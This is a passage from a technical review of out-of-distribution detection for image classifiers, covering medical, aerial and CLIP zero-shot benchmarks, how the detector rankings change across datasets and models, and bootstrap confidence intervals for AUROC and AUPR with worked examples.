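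A detector with a high AUROC can still accept a lot of clutter. ViM accepts 13.82% of the bubbles and particles when it accepts 95% of the ID plankton. Han and colleagues say that clutter makes up the vast majority of real images. If 900 of every 1,000 images were clutter and the other 100 were ID plankton, ViM would accept about 124 images of clutter and 95 of plankton, so more than half of the accepted images would be clutter.

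### Single images and windows

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied a classifier of aerial scenes that might run on a drone. They took the in-distribution data from one public dataset, RESISC45, and the shifted data from two others, AID and UCMerced. They kept only classes that the datasets share, so the shifted images show the same kinds of scene, such as beaches, but in different places and acquired in a different way.

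The shift reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.21% on the ID images to 84.37% on the UCMerced images. Six detectors that score one image at a time had AUROCs between 0.713 and 0.773, and their FPR95 was at least 83%.

Almansour and Tonguz also tested windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. A statistical test compares the features of the images in a window with those of a reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ significantly. Detection generally improved with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test detected most shifted windows even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed more images.

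Averaging scores over a window of images can reveal a shift too small to detect in one image, because chance differences between images partly cancel out. Suppose that ID scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the shift raises the mean to 0.8. The two curves overlap heavily (AUROC about 0.71), so a threshold that gives 5% false alarms would catch only 20% of the shifted images. But the average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.25 for a window of 16. The shift is then 3.2 standard deviations, and a threshold with the same false alarm rate would catch 94% of the shifted windows.

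Tests that compare whole distributions can also detect a change in spread. For example, they can flag a window of 64 images whose scores are all unusually close to the average, even though no single image would look suspicious.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive drone images often aren't. If the scores within a window had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold would rise from 5% to about 21%. Almansour and Tonguz report the detection rate only for shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. A fair comparison also needs the alarm rate on ordinary flights, including those that spend several minutes over one kind of scene.

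The study's timings also leave out the time it takes to fill a window. A drone that takes a picture every five seconds would need more than five minutes to collect 64. An alarm doesn't show which pictures are affected, so a window is better for deciding when to check or retrain a classifier than for rejecting a single picture.

### Building a test from deployment records

These cases suggest building a test from a change that someone expects. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, describe two common failures of software that outlines lung tumours. A hospital's image archive may send it a scan of another part of the body, or it may receive a chest scan showing another disease that resembles a tumour. They tested for the first failure with kidney and pancreas scans (far-OOD), and for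 the second with scans of pulmonary embolism and of patients without COVID-19 (near-OOD).

The tester then needs data in which the change really happened, and equipment records can help find it. *CURE-OOD* (2026) uses the exposure time and tube current of CT scans to form its ID and OOD groups. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses mammograms from one scanner model as ID data and those from other models as shifted data. But records don't guarantee enough images, and the smallest of these shifted groups has only 498.

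The proportions of ID and OOD images should also come from the records, at least for metrics that depend on prevalence. Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that most images in a clinic are ID, but in PhaKIR the average shifted dataset is 59 times as large as the ID test set. ViM's AUPR-Out is 99.67% and its AUPR-In is 2.46% when the OOD data is footage of other gallbladder operations. Neither number is very informative about how ViM would perform in a clinic.

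Images from one patient, operation or site should all go in either the training set or the test set. In MIDOG this is simple because each specimen contributes one region, as *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift* points out. In PhaKIR, Gutbrod and colleagues trained the classifier on four operations and took the clear in-distribution test frames from a fifth. But the smoky test frames come from all five, including the four used for training.

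This may explain a strange result. On frames with medium smoke, 21 of the 24 detectors have an AUROC below 50%, and maximum softmax probability has 23.77%. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that smoke is often away from the instruments, so the classifier may ignore it. That would explain a score near 50%, but not one so far below it. Smoky frames from a familiar operation may simply look more familiar than clear frames from a new one. Taking both kinds of test frame from the fifth operation would be a fairer test, though a single operation can't represent a hospital. (Keeping patients together also matters when a tester resamples the results.)

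The threshold should be set using ID data, and so should a detector's other settings. The multi-layer Mahalanobis distance fits its layer weights on a mixture of ID and OOD examples. Gutbrod and colleagues took the OOD validation images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, and warn that this detector's results may be misleading. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that the weights changed substantially with the OOD data used to fit them. Early layers received more weight on MIDOG and later layers on ImageNet-1K, and the weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO. Their detector, PRISM, joins features from several layers and fits a single model using only ID training data.

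Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan argue for using OOD examples when the failures are predictable. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate ID scans from OOD ones. Its AUROC on pulmonary embolism was 95.8%, compared with 87.3% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same kind of features. When they left pulmonary embolism out of the training data and used only the other three OOD datasets, the AUROC fell to 91.2%. Training a detector on known failures seems reasonable if the tester also reports the result for a failure left out of training.

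### Several changes at once

Real data rarely change in only one way. Moving from one chest X-ray collection to another can change the scanners, the patients and how common each disease is. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge the same problem with their aerial datasets. A test with such data can show whether a detector detects the new source, but not which difference it responded to. MIDOG partly solves this by including domains where only the scanner or only the tumour type changes, though all its ID images come from one laboratory.

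Detectors can also use shortcuts, which are signs of an image's source unrelated to the intended change. Many of the surgical videos in OpenMIBOOD have a black border, which Gutbrod and colleagues cropped out so that a detector couldn't use it. They also rotated the brain scans from one MRI machine that stored them in a different orientation. Other tests deliberately count such marks as OOD, such as rulers in skin images and text in ultrasound images in *DIsoN* (2025).

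File formats can leave less visible traces. Aubreville and colleagues exported all the MIDOG images in the same lossless format, but the scanners' own software had already compressed them with different settings. A detector might therefore recognise a scanner partly by its compression. A tester could check this by recompressing some ID images with other settings and seeing whether their OOD scores rise. If a hospital only wants to know when the scanner has changed, reading the model name from the file would be simpler than using a detector.

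Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested their detectors for shortcuts by leaving one kind of in-distribution scan out of training and counting how many of those scans the detectors flagged. For scanner manufacturers and the use of contrast dye, the detectors flagged at most 15% on average. But they flagged about 43% for one group of reconstruction kernels, the filters that control how sharp a CT image looks. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan attribute this to other differences between scans that go along with the kernel. Even if they are right, a hospital that switched to such scans would still get the false alarms.

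## A seventeen-dataset audit: whether the best detector stays the best

The detector ranking on ImageNet-1K nearly reversed on the medical benchmarks, and Noda and colleagues found that the best detector on their ImageNet tests was the worst on wildlife pictures. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals more systematically in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*. They ran seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, including birds, food, satellite images and line drawings, to see whether the best detector on one dataset would also be the best on the others.

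All seven detectors use CLIP and are zero-shot, so the user only has to name the known classes, not train a classifier for the task. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) describes how the similarity between the image and a text for each class, such as "a photo of the dog", serves as that class's logit. Scores such as maximum softmax probability can then be computed as they are for a trained classifier.

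MaxLogit uses the highest similarity. MSP and MCM both use the largest softmax probability, but MSP first multiplies the similarities by CLIP's scale factor. GL-MCM also uses separate parts of the image. Two of the seven need more than class names. The Mahalanobis distance needs unlabelled ID images, and NegLabel needs WordNet, from which it takes roughly 10,000 words for things outside the known classes.

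### Native and reference-shift evaluations

A native evaluation uses the OOD sets that OpenOOD v1.5 provides for an ID dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-1K. OpenOOD has no such sets for CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, so De la Jara and colleagues used ImageNet's OOD sets instead. They call this a reference-shift evaluation. The OOD images stay the same while the ID dataset changes, so any difference in the results comes from the ID images and their class names.

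The drawback is that the OOD images may show known classes. De la Jara and colleagues didn't filter out these overlaps, and they describe the evaluations as stress tests rather than strict tests of new classes.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for some of the datasets. The last two rows leave out the DTD dataset because the OOD images include pictures from it.

| ID dataset | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
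|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Painting | 89 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 83 | 90 | 50 |
| MNIST | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
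| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

Every detector exceeds 80% on at least one dataset, but six of the seven do so on Painting, which may just be a hard dataset (or one with a lot of overlap). The better evidence is that detectors fail on different datasets. NegLabel is the best of the seven on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The Mahalanobis distance accepts 96% of the OOD images on ImageNet-1K and almost none on EuroSAT, though satellite images look so unlike the OOD photographs that style alone might separate them.

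### How strong the match is, and how clear

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two quantities. The *level* is the image's highest similarity to any class name, and the *sharpness* is the level minus the image's average similarity to all class names.

Suppose there are three known classes. One image has similarities of 0.32, 0.22 and 0.21, and another has 0.22, 0.12 and 0.11. The first image is a much stronger match, but the best class stands out equally in both. MaxLogit separates the two images because it uses the level. MCM gives them exactly the same score, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. With K classes, and similarities that vary little compared with the constant T that divides them before the softmax, MCM's probability is approximately

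1/K + (highest − average)/(K·T)

so it measures only sharpness. In the audit, replacing MCM with this difference changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on the core benchmarks.

On ImageNet-1K, MCM beats MaxLogit, with an FPR95 of 61% against 75%. With 1,000 varied class names, a known object usually matches one name much better than the rest, while most unfamiliar images don't. On CUB-200 the order reverses, with 23% for MCM and 2% for MaxLogit. All the class names in CUB-200 are birds, so a photograph of a bird probably matches many of them well, and no single name stands out much. But the photograph still matches those names better than a picture of a truck does.

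This also limits what we can conclude from the CUB-200 result. Most of the OOD images presumably show no bird, so a detector can do well by recognising birds in general. An unknown bird species would probably match the class names strongly too, and MaxLogit might then lose its advantage. Holding out some of the 200 species, as Ahmed and Courville recommend, would be a better test for someone building a bird identification app.

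On EuroSAT, sharpness performs worse than chance. CLIP's texts describe photographs, and satellite images match none of the class names clearly. De la Jara and colleagues write that MCM approaches chance there, but its AUROC in their full results is 20.2%, so it usually ranks a satellite image as more likely to be OOD than an actual OOD photograph.

Some of the differences may come from scaling. Without CLIP's scale factor, energy mostly follows the average similarity, which helps explain its 97% on ImageNet-1K. With a large enough factor, the highest similarity would dominate and energy would behave much like MaxLogit. MSP and MCM apply the same formula at different scales, and they score 77% and 23% on CUB-200. Leaderboards should therefore list each score's scale along with its name.

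NegLabel fails for another reason. It picks nearly the same words for every ID dataset, and about 90% of them overlap with those it picks for ImageNet. These words lower MCM's FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raise it by 38.4 points on MNIST.

### Replacing CLIP

In a separate study, De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two newer vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They used the five detectors that need neither WordNet nor ID images, and tested them on 13 units of ID data (12 datasets, plus six picture styles from DomainNet counted as one unit). The best detector depended on the model in 7 of the 13 units. On CIFAR-10, for example, MaxLogit is best with CLIP and SigLIP2, but MCM is best with PE-Core.

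Some of these changes hardly matter. On DomainNet, one of the seven, even the best detector accepts more than 80% of the OOD images with each model. The full results also offer some support for choosing a single detector. MaxLogit has the lowest mean FPR95 with all three models, at 41.3%, 31.1% and 27.1%, and it wins 22 of the 39 combinations of model and unit. But with CLIP it comes fourth of five on ImageNet-1K, so anyone looking only at that benchmark would probably have rejected it.

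De la Jara and colleagues also use the audit to motivate a method, the Complementary Evidence Guard. It converts an existing score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images, then uses the most suspicious of the three. With CLIP, it lowered MCM's average FPR95 over five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%, but they had developed it on samples from those same tasks. When they kept the settings fixed and switched to the other two models, the averages still improved, but MCM got worse on five of the ten individual tests.

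### Changes to an ordinary classifier

Rankings can also change when the data stay the same. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained three publicly available versions of ResNet on CIFAR-10. All three are adapted to small images, but they differ in details such as filter size and number of layers. The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent, with house numbers as the OOD data. The local outlier factor compares the density of training features around an input with the density around its neighbours.

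| Version | Accuracy | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.50 | 89.44 | 88.99 | 91.29 | 92.54 | 87.49 |
| B | 93.64 | 85.32 | 80.05 | 90.07 | 93.61 | 91.36 |
| C | 92.91 | 76.60 | 70.13 | 89.69 | 88.94 | 89.96 |

Accuracy varies by less than 2 points across versions, but the AUROC of maximum logit varies by almost 19. The local outlier factor ranks last of the seven detectors tested with version A but first with version C, so a paper that reports only "ResNet" omits a detail that can change the ranking. In another experiment, retraining a ResNet with ten random seeds changed maximum logit's AUROC by less than 5 points on the same task, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

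The best detector can also depend on the metric. In three of six comparisons in the supplement, Szyc and colleagues report one winner by AUROC and another at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds the same dependence at a larger scale, with 56 ImageNet models trained in different ways. No detector is best for all of them, so the paper ranks detectors by their average position across the models. This seems more useful than a result from one ResNet-50, the network researchers often use to validate a detector.

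### The number of classes

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) argue that benchmarks have overlooked the number of training classes. They trained classifiers on datasets with 10 to 200 classes. One of their main findings is that Monte Carlo dropout, which Jaeger and colleagues used in their softmax baseline, helps when there are many classes but not when there are few.

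Dropout gave worse results on eight of nine tests with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and better results on all nine with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. But the two datasets also contain different images, so a fairer comparison uses the CIFAR-100 images twice, once with 100 narrow classes and once with those classes merged into broader ones. Dropout helped on five of nine tests both times, so this comparison gives no evidence that the number of classes mattered.

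De la Jara and colleagues isolated the effect better by giving CLIP random subsets of the ImageNet classes and keeping the OOD images fixed. As the number of classes grew, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM. A likely reason is that each extra class name gives an OOD image another chance of a strong match.

For ordinary classifiers, the pattern seems to reverse. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which maximum logit beat maximum softmax probability by more than 10 points of AUROC on some large datasets but only slightly on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the gap by suggesting that similar classes split the softmax probability, so even a familiar image gets a low maximum. A rule such as "use maximum logit when there are many classes" may therefore hold for one kind of model and fail for another.

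### What counts as unseen

CLIP's training data, a vast collection of captioned images from the web, almost certainly includes zebras, while CIFAR-10 has none. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) defined the task using only the names of the known classes. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that an image is therefore OOD if it belongs to none of the classes that the user names, regardless of what was in CLIP's pretraining data. This means a detector can be zero-shot even if that data included many images of the OOD classes.

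This definition suits a photo app that sorts pictures into a user's list of categories. If CLIP can recognise a zebra, that helps the app reject a zebra photo when zebras aren't on the list. The definition is less suitable for showing that a system would notice something nobody anticipated. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns that some detectors may identify OOD classes they have already learned instead of inferring that an image is unfamiliar. It recommends testing on specialised data, such as pathology slides and satellite images.

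The problem with this remedy is that CLIP may not have learned the ID classes there either. *COOkeD* calls this "zero-shot shift", and reports that with texture images as ID data, a small ResNet-18 trained on textures was much better than zero-shot CLIP at near-OOD detection. A poor score on satellite images could therefore mean that the OOD classes are new to CLIP, or just that CLIP represents satellite images poorly. Reporting classification accuracy on the ID images would help distinguish these explanations.

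A more direct check is to search the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for large vision-language models, estimates how much its OOD images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of those models. However, the check used images from the training part of the COCO collection, while the test images come from the validation part. It also can't cover data that companies keep private.

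### Leaderboards and retesting

De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting each detector's worst dataset and retesting whenever the ID data or the model changes. The worst result can correct a misleadingly good average. For example, the Mahalanobis distance has the best mean in the audit, 34.9%, but is nearly useless on ImageNet-1K.

But the worst result depends heavily on which datasets the tester includes. Without CIFAR-100, NegLabel's worst would fall from 89% to 70%. The worst result also doesn't distinguish hard datasets from bad choices of detector. I'd add each detector's largest gap from the best one on the same dataset. With CLIP and the five detectors from the separate study, that gap is about 40 points for MaxLogit and 76 for GL-MCM, both on EuroSAT. Painting barely affects this figure because all five detectors do badly on it.

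Retesting on the intended data answers the user's question more directly, but it requires suitable OOD images, which someone who chose a zero-shot detector for lack of data may not have. For detectors that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, *M3OOD* (2025) offers a partial substitute for retesting. It learns from results on earlier datasets which detector to pick for a new one, and its picks ranked better on average than any fixed detector. The evidence comes from only four families of video data, so it's unclear how well this would work for a very different application.

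A common leaderboard is still worth keeping, partly because researchers can check their own versions of a detector against published results. Before their audit, De la Jara and colleagues ran their versions of MCM and NegLabel on a standard ImageNet test and got FPR95s of 42.7% and 26.0%, close to the published 43.9% and 25.4%. This made it easier to rule out a programming error. A leaderboard can also suggest which detectors to try, but the shortlist should draw on several kinds of data, since Energy came last on ImageNet-1K but was the best of the five class-name detectors on satellite images.

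## Bootstrapping AUROC and AUPR for one detector

Leaderboards usually show a single AUROC for each detector and dataset. A different sample of the same kinds of images would have given a slightly higher or lower number, and a confidence interval estimates by how much. If a tester could draw many test sets and compute a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the AUROC that an unlimited test set would give.

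Nobody draws many test sets, so the bootstrap imitates them by resampling the one at hand. The detector doesn't have to run again, because the bootstrap only needs the scores:

1. From the n OOD scores, draw n at random with replacement. Some scores will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the ID scores, separately.
3. Compute AUROC and AUPR on the resampled scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.
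5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the two ends of the 95% interval.

This method is a percentile bootstrap because it takes the ends of the interval from percentiles, and it is stratified because it draws from the ID and OOD inputs separately. Without stratification, a tester would draw from one pooled list, and the number of OOD inputs would vary between resamples. With the seven toy inputs, about 2.3% of pooled resamples would contain only ID or only OOD inputs, so their AUROC would be undefined.

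The toy example had OOD scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 and ID scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with an AUROC of 0.833. Suppose one resample gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 for OOD and 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 for ID. The 0.9 is higher than all four ID scores, and each 0.3 is higher than only one. The OOD score is therefore higher in 6 of the 12 pairs, so this resample's AUROC is 0.5.

The toy data have only 27 × 256 = 6,912 equally likely resamples, few enough to compute the whole distribution. The interval runs from 0.333 to 1, so seven inputs are too few to rule out that the detector is worse than guessing. The lower end is also unstable, because an AUROC of 0.333 or less occurs in 2.55% of the resamples, just over the 2.5% cutoff, and the next possible value is 0.5. A tester who draws resamples at random could get either 0.333 or 0.5 as the lower end.

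### How many resamples

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used 10,000 stratified resamples to test SITN, a detector that turns each image back into noise with a generative model and checks whether the noise looks Gaussian. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 resamples for a medical detector.

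With 1,000 resamples, about 25 should fall below the true 2.5th percentile, give or take 10, so the reported lower limit may be anywhere from about the 1.5th to the 3.5th percentile. With 10,000, the range narrows to between the 2.2nd and the 2.8th. SciPy draws 9,999 by default. With that number, each end of the interval is the value from a single resample (the 250th from the bottom or the 250th from the top) instead of an average of two.

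André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found that the bootstrap took seconds on test sets of up to 250 images, so there's little reason to use fewer than 10,000 resamples on a test set of that size. But extra resamples only remove simulation noise. A million resamples of the toy data would give a stable lower limit of 0.333 without narrowing the interval.

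### Ties

Resampling with replacement duplicates some scores, so nearly every resample will contain ties even if the detector never gives two images the same score. AUROC counts a tie between an ID and an OOD input as half. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPR, also needs a rule for handling ties.

In the resample above, the two OOD scores of 0.3 are tied. No threshold can flag one without the other, so one option is to assign both the precision after the pair, 3/6. Average precision is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 0.667. If the software instead ranks them one at a time, the first gets a precision of 2/5 and the second 3/6, and the average is 0.633.

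Ties between ID and OOD inputs can distort average precision much more. Suppose a useless detector gives all seven toy inputs the same score. If tied inputs share a threshold, average precision is 3/7, or 0.429, which is the share of OOD inputs. If the software instead ranks the inputs one at a time, average precision is 1 when the OOD inputs come first in the file and 0.321 when they come last. A shared threshold is safer because the result doesn't depend on file order.

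Such ties occur in real scores. SITN's score is the larger of two percentiles among familiar validation images, so every image more extreme than all the validation images gets exactly 1. In the test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Bomatter and colleagues found 18 images tied at the highest score. With 36,000 images, this tie hardly affects AUROC, but it can matter more for AUPR because the precision curve starts with the highest-scoring images.

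Ties probably also explain one of the stranger intervals that Lotfi and colleagues report. On a set of small medical images, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 100%, with an interval from 44.1% to 100%. They set the threshold where the detector catches 95% of OOD images. If slightly more than 5% of OOD images have a softmax probability that rounds to exactly 1, they all share the lowest possible OOD score, so the threshold has to drop to that score and the detector flags every image. In a resample with slightly fewer of those images, the threshold can stay above that score, and the false-alarm rate falls by more than half. An interval this lopsided is a good reason to inspect the scores.

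### Two formulas to check the bootstrap

Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error of AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n OOD and m ID inputs, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input, and Q₂ the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. Both shortcuts assume that the scores follow exponential distributions, so the result is only a rough guide for other shapes.

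With an AUROC of 0.80, 100 OOD inputs and 1,000 ID inputs, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The standard error is about 0.027, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 0.75 to 0.85.

A published bootstrap suggests that the Hanley–McNeil formula can be quite a good rough guide. Lotfi and colleagues also tested their detector on brain scans, with 155 ID and roughly 2,050 OOD scans, and report an AUROC of 84.61% with a bootstrap interval from 82.12% to 87.16%. The formula gives 82.3% to 86.9%. If the widths of the two intervals had differed by a factor of two or more, that would have been a reason to check for a programming error or very unusual scores.

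DeLong's method, from 1988, makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Each OOD input gets the share of ID inputs that score below it, with ties counted as half, and each ID input gets the share of OOD inputs that score above it. The average of either list is the AUROC. The squared standard error is

SE² = (variance of the OOD list)/n + (variance of the ID list)/m

In the toy example, the OOD list is 0.5, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.083, and the ID list is 1, 1, 0.667 and 0.667, with a variance of 0.037. The standard error is therefore √(0.083/3 + 0.037/4) = 0.192. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.175. (DeLong's method is better known as a test for comparing two detectors, which is how Lotfi and colleagues use it.)

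These are the intervals that the different methods give for the toy AUROC of 0.833:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Hanley–McNeil | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| DeLong | 0.46 | 1.21 |

The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the estimate, so a long lower tail becomes a long upper one. Three of the four intervals extend above 1, the maximum AUROC. The percentile interval can't, because each bootstrap value is the AUROC of a resampled set of scores. On a large test set with an AUROC well below 1, the four methods should give nearly the same interval.

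### The smaller group governs

DeLong's formula also shows why a huge ID set doesn't make up for a small OOD set. The first term is divided by the number of OOD inputs and the second by the number of ID inputs, so adding ID inputs can shrink only the second term.

In the example with 100 OOD inputs and an AUROC of 0.80, increasing the ID inputs from 1,000 to 45,000 lowers the Hanley–McNeil standard error from 0.0272 to 0.0267. Increasing the OOD inputs to 1,000 instead, with the ID inputs still at 1,000, lowers it to 0.0099. With more ID inputs, we can estimate more precisely where each of the 100 OOD inputs ranks, but another 100 OOD inputs might have been easier or harder to detect.

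OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark has 45,000 ID images. With that many, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of about 0.3 points on SSB-hard (49,000 images) and 0.7 points on NINCO (5,879 images). Both margins are calculated as if every image were an independent draw, which is doubtful for NINCO for reasons given in the next section.

In medicine, the ID set is often smaller than the OOD set. Maximum softmax probability achieved an AUROC of about 0.56 on the MIDOG test, which has only 251 ID crops. With so few, that score would have a margin of error of at least 3.4 points, however many OOD crops the benchmark added. Several detectors near the bottom of the MIDOG ranking are within 3.4 points of each other.

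### Chance AUPR depends on the mix

A detector that flags images at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set. *Precision–Recall Curves*, from the documentation for the statistics program MedCalc, gives its AUPR as the prevalence, which here is the share of OOD images in the test set. Images flagged at random include the same share of OOD images as the whole test set.

With 45,000 ID images, chance AUPR-Out is 49,000/94,000, or about 0.52, for SSB-hard and 5,879/50,879, or about 0.12, for NINCO. An AUPR-Out of 0.50 would be slightly worse than chance on SSB-hard but more than four times chance on NINCO, so averaging the scores from the two datasets would have no clear meaning.

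Precision depends on prevalence in the same way. Let π be the prevalence of OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule,

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

where recall is the share of OOD inputs flagged. Suppose a detector flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Its precision is 0.94 if half of the inputs are OOD, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.14 if 1% are. In the last case, six out of seven alarms are false, although nothing about the detector or its threshold has changed.

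The medical benchmark contains an unusually clear example. Lotfi and colleagues used abdominal CT scans as ID data and included two sets of chest X-rays among the OOD data:

| OOD set | OOD images | ID images | AUROC | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestMNIST | 22,433 | 17,778 | 98.97% | 99.02% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 624 | 17,778 | 97.87% | 57.47% |

The AUROCs differ by about one point and the AUPRs by more than 41. The detector is somewhat worse on PneumoniaMNIST, but most of the gap in AUPR arises because ChestMNIST has many more images. To catch 95% of the OOD images, the detector has to flag 4.09% of ID images for ChestMNIST and 6.54% for PneumoniaMNIST. If OOD images made up 56% of the test data, as they do with ChestMNIST, those rates would give a precision of 97% for ChestMNIST and 95% for PneumoniaMNIST. If they made up 3.4%, as they do with PneumoniaMNIST, precision would be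 45% and 34%.

### What stratification assumes

Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend stratified resampling for AUPR because it keeps the prevalence the same in every resample. Whether stratification is appropriate depends on how the test set was assembled.

If the tester chose the numbers of in-distribution and OOD examples, as in the NINCO test, the prevalence is a design choice, not an estimate. A repeat of the test with new examples would use the same numbers, so it makes sense to hold them fixed when resampling. The interval then applies only to that mix of in-distribution and OOD examples.

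If a hospital instead labels the next 100 scans that arrive and finds that 10 are OOD, the following 100 might contain 5 or 15. Pooled resampling lets the number of OOD scans vary, typically between 4 and 16, so the AUPR interval includes that uncertainty. Stratified resampling leaves it out and usually gives a narrower interval. With tens of thousands of inputs, the choice matters much less. In pooled resamples of the NINCO test, the prevalence would nearly always stay between 11.3% and 11.8%.

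### Reweighting to a deployment rate

A benchmark's OOD prevalence rarely matches the prevalence in deployment, but a tester can substitute the deployment value without collecting new data. In each resample, the tester computes the recall and false-alarm rate at every OOD score, enters them in the precision formula with the deployment prevalence as π, and averages the resulting precisions. Boyd and colleagues write their estimator in this form, with π either given or taken from the data.

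In the original toy data, precision at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7 stays at 1 for any prevalence, because neither threshold produces false alarms. With π at 1%, precision at 0.3 drops from 0.6 to 0.02, and average precision falls from 0.867 to 0.673.

That 0.673 is far too optimistic, because two of its three terms depend on there being no false alarms among only four ID inputs. At a prevalence of 1%, even a false-alarm rate of 1% would make about half of the alarms false, and four inputs are too few to distinguish 1% from zero. The problem shrinks slowly with more data. With 1,000 ID inputs and a threshold that catches half of the OOD inputs, the precision is 1 if no ID input is above the threshold and 0.83 if one is. After reweighting to a low prevalence, the ID inputs with the highest scores largely determine the result, so a tester may need many more ID inputs than for AUROC. The bootstrap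 shows only part of this uncertainty, because if no ID input in the test set has a high score, no resample will contain one either.

Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of ID and OOD inputs changes. Each group must have the same score distribution in deployment as in the test. If a hospital's real OOD scans mostly show the wrong body part, but those in the test set mostly show unfamiliar diseases, changing π won't correct the result.

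The deployment rate is usually uncertain as well. Suppose someone checks 1,200 inputs from the system's records and finds 12 that are OOD. The estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.57% to 1.74%. For the detector that flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs, the precision could therefore be between 8% and 22%. A tester could draw a new π for each resample from a distribution reflecting this uncertainty, or report the result at several rates.

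### Do the intervals cover the true value?

Checking whether 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time requires knowing that value, so researchers use simulations. André and colleagues took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks and fitted a smooth distribution to each. They treated each distribution as the truth, drew thousands of test sets from it, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. They repeated this for several metrics and test set sizes.

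The percentile bootstrap was the most reliable method overall. For AUROC, it typically reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 images. The intervals were still very wide with so few images, and even with 1,000 they were typically more than 0.05 wide. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a similar width, 0.055, for an AUROC of 0.80 with 500 inputs in each group.

The basic bootstrap was usually the worst because its intervals tended to be in the wrong place. The one exception was average precision computed for each class and then averaged over classes, where basic intervals did better than percentile intervals, which approached 95% coverage unusually slowly. An interval method that works for AUROC therefore may not work for AUPR.

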